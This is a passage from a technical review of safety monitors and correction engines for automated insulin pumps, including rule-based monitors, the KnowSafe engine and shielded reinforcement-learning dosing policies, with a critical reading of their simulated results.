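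The patient from the earlier examples needs 1 unit of basal insulin per hour and normally has 2 units on board, and each extra unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. In this example, the target is 120 mg/dL and β6 is 2.4 units. Glucose is 105 mg/dL and falling. Insulin on board is 2.6 units and rising because the controller has been delivering 2 units per hour. The controller now commands 2.5 units per hour. Every condition of rule 6 holds, so the monitor predicts hypoglycemia and blocks the command.

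A reading of 105 mg/dL is harmless in itself, but this patient has 0.6 units more insulin on board than usual, enough to lower glucose by another 30 mg/dL, to 75. Half an hour at the commanded rate would deliver 0.75 units more than the patient needs and lower glucose by nearly 40 mg/dL more. If only 2.2 units were on board, rule 6 would not apply and the monitor would allow the command. If the controller then held the new rate, rule 12 would apply once insulin on board passed that rule's threshold.

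To apply the rules, the monitor translates raw data into these terms. It classifies a command by the slope of the insulin rate over a window of samples. It estimates insulin on board from a fixed curve, on which about 56 percent of a dose remains after 75 minutes.

### Fitting the thresholds

A hazard analysis can show that having a lot of insulin on board is dangerous when glucose is falling, but not how many units are dangerous for a particular patient. Zhou and colleagues learn that threshold from simulated accidents. They inject faults into the controller's software, collect the runs that end in a hazard, and adjust each threshold until the rule just covers those runs.

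For rule 6, the fit depends on the margin *r* = IOB − β6, calculated for each hazardous run. If *r* is positive, the rule covers the run. If it is negative, the threshold is too high and the monitor would miss the hazard. A large positive margin is also undesirable, because a threshold far below the dangerous level would produce alerts in harmless situations. The loss function, which the fitting procedure makes as small as possible on average, is:

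loss(*r*) = e^(−*r*) + *r* − 1 / (*r* + e^(−2*r*))

| Margin *r* | Loss |
|---|---|
| −2 | 5.37 |
| −1 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.64 |

Because of the exponential term, the loss grows exponentially for negative margins but roughly linearly for positive ones, so it penalizes a missed hazard much more than an equally large excess of caution. The loss is lowest at a margin of about a quarter of a unit, slightly on the safe side. Squared error would penalize both sides equally and put the threshold at the average of the hazardous values, which would leave many hazards outside the rule.

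Zhou and colleagues compared this loss with TeLEx, an earlier method for learning such formulas, in 50 runs with one simulated patient, an experiment they call preliminary. In the journal version of their paper, fitting with this loss took an average of 0.02 seconds, compared with 21.79 seconds for TeLEx, and the resulting monitor had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.60.

The loss includes only hazardous runs. This is convenient when an engineer has few hazardous runs or few safe ones, but it means the loss does not penalize false alarms. The only protection against them is that the fit keeps each threshold close to the dangerous values.

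### Zero insulin or a fixed maximum

The monitor replaces the controller's command with zero insulin when a rule predicts low glucose, and with a fixed maximum dose when a rule predicts high glucose. If no rule applies, the command goes to the pump unchanged. The size of the correction does not depend on how high glucose is, how much insulin is on board or how soon the hazard would begin.

A false alarm for high glucose is much riskier than one for low glucose, even if it lasts only half an hour. Suppose the same patient is stable at 130 mg/dL on 1 unit of insulin per hour, and the maximum is 4 units per hour. Half an hour of falsely predicted low glucose withholds 0.5 units, and glucose eventually settles about 25 mg/dL higher, at 155. Half an hour of falsely predicted high glucose delivers 1.5 extra units, which lowers glucose by 75 mg/dL, to 55.

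The rules for low glucose would stop the pump once glucose was falling below target, but by then the patient would already have received the extra insulin.

In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues instead assume that the monitor alerts the patient, who checks the command and suspends it by hand, so a false alarm causes annoyance but no new hazard. This removes the danger of the maximum dose, but the monitor no longer corrects commands automatically. The simulated patient in these tests has gone to bed after dinner, so a real patient would have to wake up and judge an insulin command during the night.

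### The simulated faults

Zhou and colleagues ran OpenAPS in Glucosym, a simulator with models of ten real patients, and the basal-bolus controller in the UVA/Padova simulator, which the FDA accepts for preclinical tests. They used ten patient profiles in each simulator. Each run lasted 12.5 hours (150 readings), with no meals or exercise and a starting glucose between 80 and 200 mg/dL.

Each patient went through 882 runs that each had one temporary fault. Zhou and colleagues' later *KnowSafe* paper breaks these runs down into combinations of three start times, three durations, seven starting glucose values and 14 errors. Half of the errors changed the glucose value inside the controller and half changed its insulin output. An error could freeze the value, add to it, subtract from it, or force it to a maximum or minimum.

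Many faults did no harm because the controller or the patient's body compensated for them. A hazard followed in 33.9 percent of Glucosym runs and 39.3 percent of UVA/Padova runs. In Glucosym, 30.6 percent of runs led to too much insulin and only 3.4 percent to too little, so those tests provide much more evidence about preventing low blood sugar than high blood sugar. In UVA/Padova, the figures were 21.0 and 18.5 percent.

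In 7.1 percent of the hazardous OpenAPS runs, the hazard began before the fault did, so the unmodified controller was responsible for some of the danger. The monitor can in principle catch the controller's own errors too.

The test is easier than ordinary life because it includes no meals. A meal can raise glucose far more than a small controller error can, and a large mealtime dose raises insulin on board well above any overnight level. Thresholds that work overnight may therefore not work at mealtimes.

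### Hazards prevented and hazards caused

The journal version compares the rule-based monitor with several others. One follows general medical guidelines and alerts when glucose leaves its normal range, changes sharply or stays unusually low or high for too long. A model-predictive monitor uses equations of glucose metabolism to estimate glucose after the next command. Two more are neural networks, one a multilayer perceptron and the other a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which retains information from earlier readings. Zhou and colleagues scored them all with the tolerance window described earlier.

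| Monitor | Missed, Glucosym | F1, Glucosym | Missed, UVA/Padova | F1, UVA/Padova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 32% | 0.72 | Under 1% | 0.75 |
| Model-predictive | 34% | 0.71 | 2% | 0.96 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 7% | 0.89 | 56% | 0.71 |
| LSTM network | 6% | 0.81 | 6% | 0.95 |
| Twelve rules, thresholds not learned | 30% | 0.81 | 4% | 0.89 |
| Twelve rules, thresholds learned | 2% | 0.96 | 3% | 0.97 |

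The rules with learned thresholds have the highest F1 score in both simulators, but the size of their lead varies greatly between the two. In Glucosym, learning the thresholds cut missed hazards from 30 to 2 percent. In the UVA/Padova simulator, learning them had little room to improve the results, and the model-predictive monitor did almost as well. One check of the rules takes about 16 microseconds on a desktop computer, roughly a thousandth of the time either neural network takes, which matters for a monitor meant to run inside a pump.

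A correct prediction is useful only if the correction works. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues attached the same fallback to the rule-based monitor and to others, including the model-predictive monitor and a decision tree (a learned sequence of yes-or-no questions about the data).

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, thresholds learned | 54% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
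| Model-predictive | 4.3% | 123 |

The model-predictive monitor failed mainly because it warned of hazards only a short time ahead, when the insulin that would cause low blood sugar was already in the body. In the journal version, the twelve rules produced alerts an average of about 100 minutes before the hazard, which is longer than insulin takes to reach its peak effect.

Even so, the rules failed to prevent 46 percent of hazards. The 100-minute average includes some alerts that came much later, and the fallback was crude. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result with a purely rule-based engine they built as a comparison for *KnowSafe*. It prevented 50.9 percent of hazards, and they suggest that its rules gave the right kind of correction but not the amount.

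Eight new hazards is reassuringly few, but the test probably accounts for part of that. Most Glucosym hazards were lows, for which the fallback is to stop insulin, and a mistaken stop is the less dangerous error. The decision tree's 227 new hazards better show how many the same fallback can cause when the monitor triggering it is worse at detecting when to intervene.

### Why a 1 percent error rate affects one run in ten

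For the same alerts, the 2021 monitor had a false positive rate of 1 percent or less when each sample counted as one case, and 10 to 12 percent when each simulation counted as one case.

For the second figure, Zhou and colleagues split each run at the start of the fault and score the two parts separately. A single alert in a part without a hazard makes that whole part a false positive. One false alert in 150 hazard-free readings therefore gives an error rate of 0.7 percent by the first method and 100 percent by the second.

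If false alerts occurred independently in 1 percent of readings, 78 percent of hazard-free runs would contain at least one. The actual figure is much lower, so the false alerts must cluster in a minority of runs. Clustering is helpful for an alarm that only makes a noise, because the patient has one disturbed night instead of many. It is less desirable for an override, because an hour of continuous fallback changes glucose far more than twelve five-minute interventions spread over several weeks.

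If each run represents one night, a rate of 10 to 12 percent means a false override every eight to ten nights. Most of these would do no serious harm, judging by the eight new hazards among thousands of hazard-free runs. The journal version gives the same rate of 10 percent per simulation in Glucosym and 6 percent in the UVA/Padova simulator.

Zhou and colleagues added a neural network that estimates the time until the predicted hazard, so that they could filter out false alarms. Discarding alerts with an implausibly long estimate reduced the false positive rate by 61.8 percent in Glucosym and 44.3 percent in the UVA/Padova simulator. But the estimates were wrong by 45 minutes on average, so the filter may also discard correct early alerts, which leave the most time to act. It also adds a neural network to a monitor whose main advantage was that people could read and verify it.

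A simpler improvement was to have the monitor examine a sequence of commands instead of each command alone. This produced fewer false alarms but slightly more missed hazards.

### One patient's thresholds or everyone's

One reason to learn thresholds for each patient is that the simulated patients responded differently to the same faults. Across ten profiles, the share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7 to 92.4 percent.

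The same insulin threshold carries different risks for different patients. Suppose one extra unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in one patient and 80 mg/dL in another, and both start at 120 mg/dL. An extra 1.5 units would take the first patient to 75 mg/dL. The same calculation gives zero for the second, which in practice means a medical emergency. A monitor with a threshold that suits the first patient would therefore intervene far too late for the second.

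The 2021 paper tested this by learning thresholds from one set of patients and applying them to others. In the three patients whose results it reports, the monitor missed 21 to 28 percent of hazards. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues again learned thresholds from 70 percent of the patients and tested them on the other 30 percent, and the average loss was smaller.

| Source of thresholds | False positive rate | Missed hazards | F1 |
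|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without faults | 1% | 27% | 0.83 |
| Other patients' runs with faults | 8% | 8% | 0.89 |
| The same patient's runs with faults | 1% | Under 1% | 0.96 |

The 8 percent false positive rate may be the bigger obstacle to using shared thresholds, because at 288 readings a day it produces about 23 false alerts.

The best-scoring monitor in this table is also the hardest to reproduce in real life, because it requires recordings of the patient in danger after controller faults, and nobody can ethically inject those faults into a person's insulin pump. The scores are also higher because the monitor was tested on new runs of the same patient, with the same kinds of fault that were used to set the thresholds.

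Zhou and colleagues suggest building a simulated copy of the patient from medical tests or ordinary device data, but acknowledge that transfer from simulation to reality may be difficult. The alternative is to learn the thresholds from normal operation, but thresholds learned from fault-free runs missed 27 percent of hazards.

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on data from a six-month trial in which 168 people wore a t:slim X2 pump with Control-IQ. The data included real episodes of low and high glucose, so the thresholds could be learned from each patient's own history. The monitor's F1 score was 0.86, well below the 0.96 and 0.97 in simulation. It predicted 99.5 percent of the serious events, which the trial defined as at least 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL or at least two hours above 300. The monitor ran only on recorded data and never changed a dose, so the test cannot show whether overrides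 would have prevented the events.

A patient's needs also change with time. Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri (2026), in *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery*, observe that manufacturers and clinicians still often tune insulin systems for the population, with little adjustment during use. Their method updates the controller's settings from each day's glucose data. In 100 simulated adults, time in range rose by 2 percent after four weeks and 4 percent after 17 weeks. A monitor could update its thresholds similarly, but with more risk, because a stretch of unusual data could loosen a limit just before the patient needed it.

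### When the glucose reading is wrong

In half of the simulated faults, the controller used a wrong glucose value while the monitor still had the right one. This reasonably represents a software error inside the controller, but not a faulty sensor, which would give both the wrong value.

Even small random errors are a problem for some monitors. In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) gave their neural monitors sensor data with added random noise, whose standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 1 times that of the data. In the Glucosym simulator, the F1 score of the LSTM monitor fell by 36.8 percent and that of the multilayer perceptron by 9.1 percent. In the UVA/Padova simulator, the perceptron's F1 score rose with more noise, although precision, the share of alerts that are correct, fell. The score apparently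 rose because the perceptron had been missing many hazards, and the noise set off so many extra alerts that some were correct by chance.

The networks became more resistant to noise when they were trained with the rules as an added penalty. Zhou and colleagues applied the noise to neural monitors, so the results do not carry over directly to the twelve rules. But most of the rules depend on whether glucose is rising or falling, and noise affects a trend more than a level.

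Suppose glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL per reading and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 mg/dL. A monitor that compares the last two readings would get the direction wrong 41 percent of the time. Fitting a line through six readings would reduce this to about 8 percent, but the trend would then describe the past 25 minutes and lag behind any sudden change.

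Averaging does not help when the sensor is consistently wrong, and the fallback can then increase the danger. If the sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, a patient at 100 mg/dL appears to be at 140, above a target of 120. If the patient also has little insulin on board and the controller stops insulin, as a cautious one might when glucose is dropping, rule 9 applies and the monitor replaces a safe command with the maximum dose.

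## A safety engine that plans a path back to the target range

The rule-based monitor had only two corrections, zero insulin and a fixed maximum dose, and nearly half of the hazards in its tests happened anyway. KnowSafe replaces them with a series of doses computed for the patient's current state. Zhou and colleagues first posted it in 2023 and published a revised version in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2025. They call it a safety engine, meaning a monitor that also computes the replacement commands. The controllers it guards are again OpenAPS and the basal-bolus program, both conventional, but the engine itself uses two neural networks to predict glucose and a third to choose doses.

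### Two predictors and a deadline

The two predictors are LSTM networks that forecast glucose and insulin on board from recent readings and commands. The short-range predictor covers the next 30 minutes (6 five-minute cycles), and the long-range predictor covers the next two hours (24 cycles). The engine runs the short-range predictor first because it is more accurate, and runs the long-range one only if the first predicts no danger.

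A predicted glucose value below 70 or above 180 mg/dL counts as a hazard. The deadline is the number of cycles until the first such value. If glucose is 84 mg/dL and the forecast for the next six cycles is 82, 79, 77, 74, 72 and 69, the sixth value is the first below 70, so the engine sets the deadline at 6 cycles.

During training, Zhou and colleagues penalize the networks for forecasting a larger change in one cycle than is physically plausible. Suppose the plausible change is between −5 and +3 mg/dL per cycle, the limits the engine later uses for planning. If glucose is at 100 mg/dL, a forecast of 97 adds no penalty, but a forecast of 90 adds one based on its distance from 95, the nearest plausible value. These limits suit a night when glucose changes slowly, but glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute drops by 10 mg/dL in a single five-minute cycle. A penalty with these limits would teach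 the network to underestimate such a fall.

| Predictor | Simulator | Typical glucose error (mg/dL) | Hazardous runs missed | Hazard-free runs with a false alarm | Typical deadline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range | Glucosym | 0.38 | 0% | 0.3% | Under 1 minute |
| Short-range | UVA/Padova | 2.85 | 0% | 1.2% | 1 minute |
| Long-range | Glucosym | 1.46 | 1.4% | 6.1% | 3 minutes |
| Long-range | UVA/Padova | 7.20 | 1.5% | 3.9% | 10 minutes |

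The claim of "no false negatives" in the paper's abstract is true only of the short-range predictor. The long-range predictor missed about one hazardous run in 70. The short-range predictor can still detect those hazards, but at most 30 minutes ahead, when stopping the pump has little effect on an approaching low.

The penalty for implausible forecasts was most useful in the UVA/Padova simulator, which adds noise to the sensor readings. Without the penalty, an otherwise identical long-range network missed 21.3 percent of hazardous runs instead of 1.5 percent, although its typical glucose error was only slightly larger, at 7.66 mg/dL. Average error is therefore a poor guide to how many hazards a predictor will miss. In *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, Khadem, Nemat and colleagues (2026) similarly note that, across the field, numerically accurate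 predictions are not always clinically safe.

### Searching for a permissible path

Once a predictor has found a hazard, the engine looks for a path from the patient's present state to the target range of 120 to 150 mg/dL. It could instead run every possible dose through the predictors and keep the best one, but Zhou and colleagues judged this too slow. They adapted a method that robots use to plan routes around obstacles, the rapidly exploring random tree. The tree starts with one point, the patient's present glucose and insulin on board, and grows as follows:

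1. The software picks a random combination of glucose and insulin on board.
2. It finds the point in the tree that is closest to this combination.
3. It takes a step of limited length from that point toward the random combination.
4. If the step satisfies the safety constraints, the software adds the new point to the tree.
5. If the new point allows a shorter route to any of its neighbors, the software reconnects them.

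After a fixed number of rounds, the software selects the shortest branch that ends in the target range. Every step must stay out of the hazardous region, and the whole path must be shorter than the deadline. Four further limits keep the path smooth:

| Quantity | Change per cycle | Change in that rate from one cycle to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | −5 to 3 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Insulin on board (units) | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

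With these limits, the search produced a path that satisfied the constraints in 86 to 95 percent of runs, depending on the simulator and the predictor. The same kind of search without the limits succeeded in 3 to 32 percent of runs, because it tended to plan sharp turns that a patient's glucose could not follow.

The limit on insulin on board makes the plan much gentler than a fixed maximum dose. Insulin on board can rise by at most 0.1 units per cycle, so the plan can deliver at most 1.2 units per hour more than the patient uses up. In the earlier example, a half-hour false alarm for high glucose took the patient from 130 to 55 mg/dL. A plan within the new limit would add at most 0.6 units in that time, which would leave the patient at 100 mg/dL.

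The deadline is harder to satisfy. The short-range predictor warns of a low only when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, because glucose falling 5 mg/dL per cycle from any higher value would not pass 70 within six cycles. Climbing from 100 to 120 at 3 mg/dL per cycle takes seven cycles, so no path can both respect these limits and meet a six-cycle deadline. Zhou and colleagues loosen some of the limits after a short-range alert to allow faster correction. Even so, the average path after such an alert was 15 cycles long in Glucosym and 10 in the UVA/Padova simulator, so the deadline cannot have been a strict limit in these tests.

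A long path can still be safe, because the deadline is when the hazard would occur if nothing changed. A patient whose glucose levels off at 80 mg/dL has avoided the hazard without reaching 120. A more serious problem is that the constraints limit glucose and insulin on board separately, without describing how one affects the other, so a path can require a rise that the pump cannot produce. A rise of 3 mg/dL per cycle is 36 mg/dL in an hour, but in the four-hour model from earlier, stopping a basal rate of 1 unit per hour raises glucose by only about 6 mg/dL in the first hour.

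### From a path to doses

The third network receives the planned path and returns an insulin dose for each cycle. Zhou and colleagues trained it on simulated runs, with the patient's course as the input and the doses the pump had delivered as the correct answer. The network learned which doses tend to accompany which glucose curves.

The training also includes ten rules for the right kind of correction, adapted from the monitor in the previous section. If glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is high and rising, for example, the correct action is to stop insulin. Breaking the rules adds this penalty:

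penalty = *k* × (2 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) − 1)

Here *s* is the total weight of the broken rules, and *k* scales the penalty to the size of the ordinary training error. With no rule broken, *s* is 0 and so is the penalty. If each rule has a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.46*k* for one broken rule and 0.76*k* for two, and it never exceeds *k*. The rules therefore make bad doses less likely, but training can still produce a dose that breaks a rule if it fits the recorded data well enough.

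### When the engine replans, stops or finds no path

While a correction is running, the engine sends its own doses to the pump instead of the controller's commands. After each cycle, it compares the patient's state with the planned one. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, it searches for a new path within the time left before the deadline and computes new doses. Otherwise it keeps the existing plan, which saves computation.

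The correction ends when glucose reaches the target range or the deadline passes. If the deadline passes first, the engine alerts the patient or a physician that the correction has failed. A patient at 100 mg/dL and rising could therefore get a failure alert during a successful recovery. After the alert, the published algorithm returns control to the original controller, which may still be faulty. The predictors resume in the next cycle and can trigger a new correction.

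If the search finds no path, the engine raises an alert. The published algorithm then exits its control loop without sending the pump any command and specifies no fallback dose. A real device would need one, such as stopping insulin or returning to the preset basal rate, as FlorenceM does when its sensor signal disappears.

This gap could matter most in a steep fall. If glucose is dropping by 10 mg/dL per cycle, the strict limits require the next drop to be at least 7.5 mg/dL but also no more than 5. No first step satisfies both, so unless the engine loosens the limits enough, it finds no path for a patient who urgently needs the pump to stop. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the search always found a path, so the tests provide no evidence about what happens when it fails.

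### The 6,545 hazardous runs

Zhou and colleagues used the same simulators, injected faults and nights without meals or exercise as for the rule-based monitor, with 20 patients and 17,640 runs. In 6,545 of those runs, glucose went outside 70 to 180 mg/dL when nothing intervened. They repeated these runs with KnowSafe and with five alternatives:

- The rule-based engine uses written rules both to detect hazards and to correct them.
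- Learning without domain knowledge has the same networks and path search as KnowSafe but none of the penalties or limits.
- The model-based engine uses equations of glucose metabolism to predict one cycle ahead, then corrects in much the same way as the rules.
- The single replacement network computes its own insulin dose, which goes to the pump when it has differed too much from the controller's.
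- KnowSafe without path planning keeps the predictors but has one network choose each dose directly.

| Engine | Hazards mitigated | Runs above 180 mg/dL | Runs below 70 mg/dL | Runs below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 428 | 44 | 0 |
| KnowSafe without path planning | 88.5% | 467 | 285 | 0 |
| Single replacement network | 85.4% | 499 | 459 | 39 |
| Learning without domain knowledge | 52.7% | 2,492 | 603 | 66 |
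| Rule-based | 50.9% | 1,421 | 1,792 | 370 |
| Model-based | 21.1% | 1,481 | 3,685 | 716 |

The most encouraging result is that glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL, the level at which hypoglycemia becomes serious, in any run with KnowSafe. Glucose ranged from about 20 to about 355 mg/dL without intervention and from 65.7 to 201.6 mg/dL with KnowSafe. Average glucose rose from 97 to 129 mg/dL.

The paper describes this as "successfully preventing all the hypoglycemia and hyperglycemia hazards", but by its own figures, glucose still left the range it defines as safe in 472 runs, or 7.2 percent. Most of those excursions were mild, and a patient at 66 mg/dL is in much less danger than one at 20. But the mild excursions count as failures under the definition used to calculate the 92.8 percent.

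KnowSafe may also be less successful against high glucose than it is overall. When the same group analyzed these faults for the rule-based monitor, too little insulin caused roughly 1,900 of the hazards and too much caused about 4,600. If KnowSafe's tests had a similar mix, the 428 remaining highs could be as much as 22 percent of the high-glucose hazards, although some of those highs may have begun as lows that the engine overcorrected. The 44 remaining lows would be about 1 percent of the hazards from too much insulin.

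The tests also favor the networks. Zhou and colleagues trained separate networks for each patient on three-quarters of that patient's runs and tested them on the rest. The runs repeat each fault with different starting times, durations and glucose values, so the training data probably included runs very similar to nearly every test run.

### What each component adds

Path planning contributes less than its place in the design suggests. Without it, the engine still mitigated 88.5 percent of hazards and kept glucose above 54 mg/dL in every run. The main benefit of planning was to cut the number of runs with mild lows from 285 to 44. A plan over many cycles can allow for insulin that acts hours later, whereas the simpler network chooses one dose at a time.

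Domain knowledge makes a much larger difference. Removing it cut the success rate from 92.8 to 52.7 percent. The version without it warned of hazards about as early as KnowSafe did, so early alerts alone did not produce good corrections. That version lacked domain knowledge in the predictors, the path search and the dosing network all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of the three benefited most.

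According to the abstract, KnowSafe's success rate is at least 76 percent higher than those of purely rule-based and purely data-driven methods. This is a relative difference, equal to 40 percentage points over learning without domain knowledge. The comparison leaves out the single replacement network, another purely data-driven method, which reached 85.4 percent.

The replacement network also intervened when it wasn't needed. Zhou and colleagues ran the engines on the 11,095 runs in which the original controller caused no hazard. The network took over in 96.9 percent of them and created new hazards in 21.3 percent. It was effectively a second controller, and on these runs it was less safe than the original.

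KnowSafe intervened unnecessarily in about 600 of the hazard-free runs (5.4 percent) and caused no new hazards. If each run represents one night, that is a false override about every 19 nights. The result suggests that, under these conditions, probably fewer than 0.5 percent of false overrides would cause harm. The rule-based monitor's false overrides caused eight new hazards in the earlier tests. KnowSafe's gentler corrections may have helped, as may its smaller number of false alarms.

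Zhou and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the engine's design and every parameter of its networks. This attacker corrupts the controller but pauses whenever continuing would set off an alert. Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL in every run with KnowSafe, but left that range in 2,958 runs with a learned engine that lacked domain knowledge and in 5,026 with the model-based engine. KnowSafe's two-hour forecast forces the attacker to stop early, while a one-cycle forecast lets the attacker do damage almost up to the limit. The simulated attacker only avoided alerts, but someone with the same information could also look for patient states that the predictors misjudge.

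### Corrupted sensors and running time

All of these results assume that the engine receives correct glucose readings. To see what happens when it does not, Zhou and colleagues added a detector that compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier readings and commands. It keeps a running total of the errors:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + error − *b*)

Subtracting the allowance *b* removes the error expected in normal operation, and a total S above a threshold triggers an alert. Suppose *b* is 4 mg/dL and the threshold is 20. A reading 40 mg/dL away from the prediction triggers an alert at once. Repeated errors of 6 mg/dL each add 2 to the total, so they take nearly an hour to trigger an alert. Errors of 3 mg/dL never trigger one because they are smaller than the allowance.

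With a low enough threshold, the detector caught every simulated attack. It caught large falsifications within a few cycles, and small ones did not change the insulin doses enough to cause a hazard. A reading that drifts slowly could be harder to catch, because each prediction starts from earlier readings that already contain part of the drift.

After an alert, the engine reconstructs the patient's state from the last trustworthy data and continues without the sensor. The success rate fell from 92.8 to 88.7 percent. The share of runs below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.7 to 3.5 percent, while the share above 180 rose only from 6.5 to 7.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the reconstructed state, and note that waiting for the detector also leaves less time for correction.

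The engine is easily fast enough for a five-minute control cycle. On a desktop computer, a prediction takes about 47 milliseconds, and planning a path and computing its doses takes another 54. An optimized version on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, added at most 25 milliseconds per cycle and 38 megabytes of memory. Memory may be a bigger problem than speed, because the engine is safest inside the pump, whose microcontroller usually has far less than the Raspberry Pi's 8 gigabytes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that running neural networks on such small processors might be difficult.

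### The tests on patient data

No patient has used KnowSafe. Zhou and colleagues tested its glucose predictions on recordings from a trial of predictive pump suspension, but testing its corrections on patients would have meant letting an experimental engine dose them. The 2025 version also uses a second real-world dataset, from the diabetes community.

On the trial recordings, the typical prediction error was 6.3 mg/dL, slightly lower than an earlier model's 7.2 on the same patients but far higher than the short-range predictor's 0.38 in Glucosym. The 6.3 figure covers the whole predicted trajectory, including the first few minutes, which are easy to predict.

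Predictions for a single later moment are much less accurate. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM networks on six weeks of one woman's everyday data. The networks' typical errors were about 21 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 33 mg/dL at 60 minutes. If glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL per cycle, an error of 21 mg/dL shifts the predicted time of the hazard by seven cycles, which is longer than the short-range predictor's window. The deadline, and any plan based on it, would then be of little use.

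Khadem and colleagues add that tests on recorded data can overestimate how well a predictor will work in practice, because they leave out delayed or missing readings, the burden of alarms, and the ways patients change their behavior in response to predictions. An engine that changes doses also changes the glucose values it predicts, and recorded data cannot reproduce that effect.

### A neural network as the fallback

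KnowSafe contains three networks, which makes it more complex than the OpenAPS controller it guards, so it lacks a monitor's usual advantage of being easier to verify. An engineer can calculate in advance how a fallback of zero insulin will affect a patient over the next two hours, but has to run tests to find out what the dosing network will deliver in a given state.

High accuracy does not solve this problem. Prendin and colleagues compared two networks that predicted glucose about equally well, with typical errors of 21.4 and 21.7 mg/dL when predicting 30 minutes ahead. An analysis of how each input affected the predictions showed that the slightly more accurate network had learned that insulin *raises* glucose. People take insulin when they eat, and the food then raises their glucose, so the network had attributed the meal's effect to the insulin. The other network received its insulin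 and carbohydrate data through fixed absorption curves and learned the correct relationship.

The difference appeared only when the networks were used to recommend doses. Prendin and colleagues used each network to search for the correction that would bring predicted glucose closest to 120 mg/dL, with a small penalty for using insulin. They tested the results in simulated replays of five periods when the patient's glucose had been high after a meal. With 30-minute predictions, corrections from the network with the correct relationship raised median time in range from 61 to 81 percent. The network with the reversed relationship never recommended any insulin.

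That failure was harmless because the software acted only when glucose was above 180 mg/dL. The same failure could be fatal in an engine that also corrects low glucose. If predicted glucose were 70 mg/dL and the network predicted that each unit of insulin would raise it by 5 mg/dL, the calculation would favor giving insulin to a patient who is about to become hypoglycemic.

KnowSafe has some protection against this error. Its simulated runs contain no meals, and half of the injected faults changed the insulin dose for reasons unrelated to the patient's glucose, so the training data probably show the effect of insulin fairly clearly. Its rules also penalize extra insulin when glucose is low and falling. Data from real patients, however, contain meals and no deliberate faults. Zhou and colleagues state that the networks need recalibration or retraining when the patient's physiology, surroundings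 or device settings change. Each retraining could introduce this kind of error into a component that engineers had already tested.

The published algorithm also does not monitor the engine's own doses. The predictors do not run during a correction, so the engine detects a bad dose only after the patient's state has strayed from the plan, when the insulin is already in the body. Zhou and colleagues mention that the ten rules could verify the network's output during use, but their algorithm does not do this.

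Checking the dose against the rules would add only a fraction of a millisecond. The rules only distinguish between increasing, decreasing, maintaining and stopping insulin, so they would also need a limit on the size of the dose. If a dose failed the check, the device could stop insulin when glucose was low or falling and otherwise return to the preset basal rate. Engineers could then fully verify the final check and its fallback, though not the network that proposed the dose.

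## A predictive shield for reinforcement-learning insulin policies

The monitors in the last two sections guarded conventional controllers. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested a monitor on dosing policies learned by eight reinforcement-learning algorithms, but only in simulation.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. The result is a policy, a function that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost for dangerous situations and a limit *d* on the total:

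maximize E[Σ γ^t R] subject to E[Σ γ^t C] ≤ *d*

Here R is the reward and C the cost at step *t*, E is the expected value, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The eight algorithms enforce the limit in different ways. PPO-Lag subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and increases the weight while the policy exceeds the limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update to changes that should keep the cost within the limit. In both cases, the expected cost is an average over the training simulator, so a policy that meets the limit there may still exceed it in a patient with different physiology.

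### What the policies decide

Every five minutes, the policy recommends a bolus (a single dose of insulin, possibly zero) and an amount of carbohydrate to eat, each chosen from a short list of levels. It does not control a pump directly. Basal insulin runs at a preset rate that neither the policy nor the shield can change.

In the main tests, the simulated patient follows every recommendation that passes the simulator's own limits. The simulator rejects boluses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL or within an hour of the last bolus, and it allows at most eight boluses and seven meals a day. These limits also apply without a shield, so the unshielded results include some protection.

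The policy's inputs include the time and size of the next scheduled meal. This makes the task easier than it is in ordinary life, where people eat without entering the meal into their devices. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals could invalidate the shield's forecasts.

The reward is calculated from two forecasts of the next two hours, one with the recommended action and one without it. An action earns a reward if it reduces the predicted danger. The danger score weights low glucose more heavily than high glucose. Steady glucose of 50 mg/dL, 20 below the range, scores 3.4, while steady glucose of 230 mg/dL, 50 above it, scores 1.

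### One training patient, nine new ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a program learned and those in which people use it. In medicine, the difference may be a new patient. Suppose a policy has learned to correct a glucose level of 220 mg/dL with 2 units of insulin, because each unit lowers its training patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the dose brings that patient to 120 mg/dL. If each unit lowers a new patient's glucose by 80 mg/dL, the same dose will bring the new patient to 60 mg/dL.

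Kwon and colleagues divided simulated patients into nine groups, combining three age groups (children, adolescents and adults) with three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 diabetes without one. For each group, they trained each algorithm on one patient for 5 million steps, about 48 years of simulated time. They then tested the policy on nine other patients in the group for seven simulated days, without retraining, and averaged the results over three training runs.

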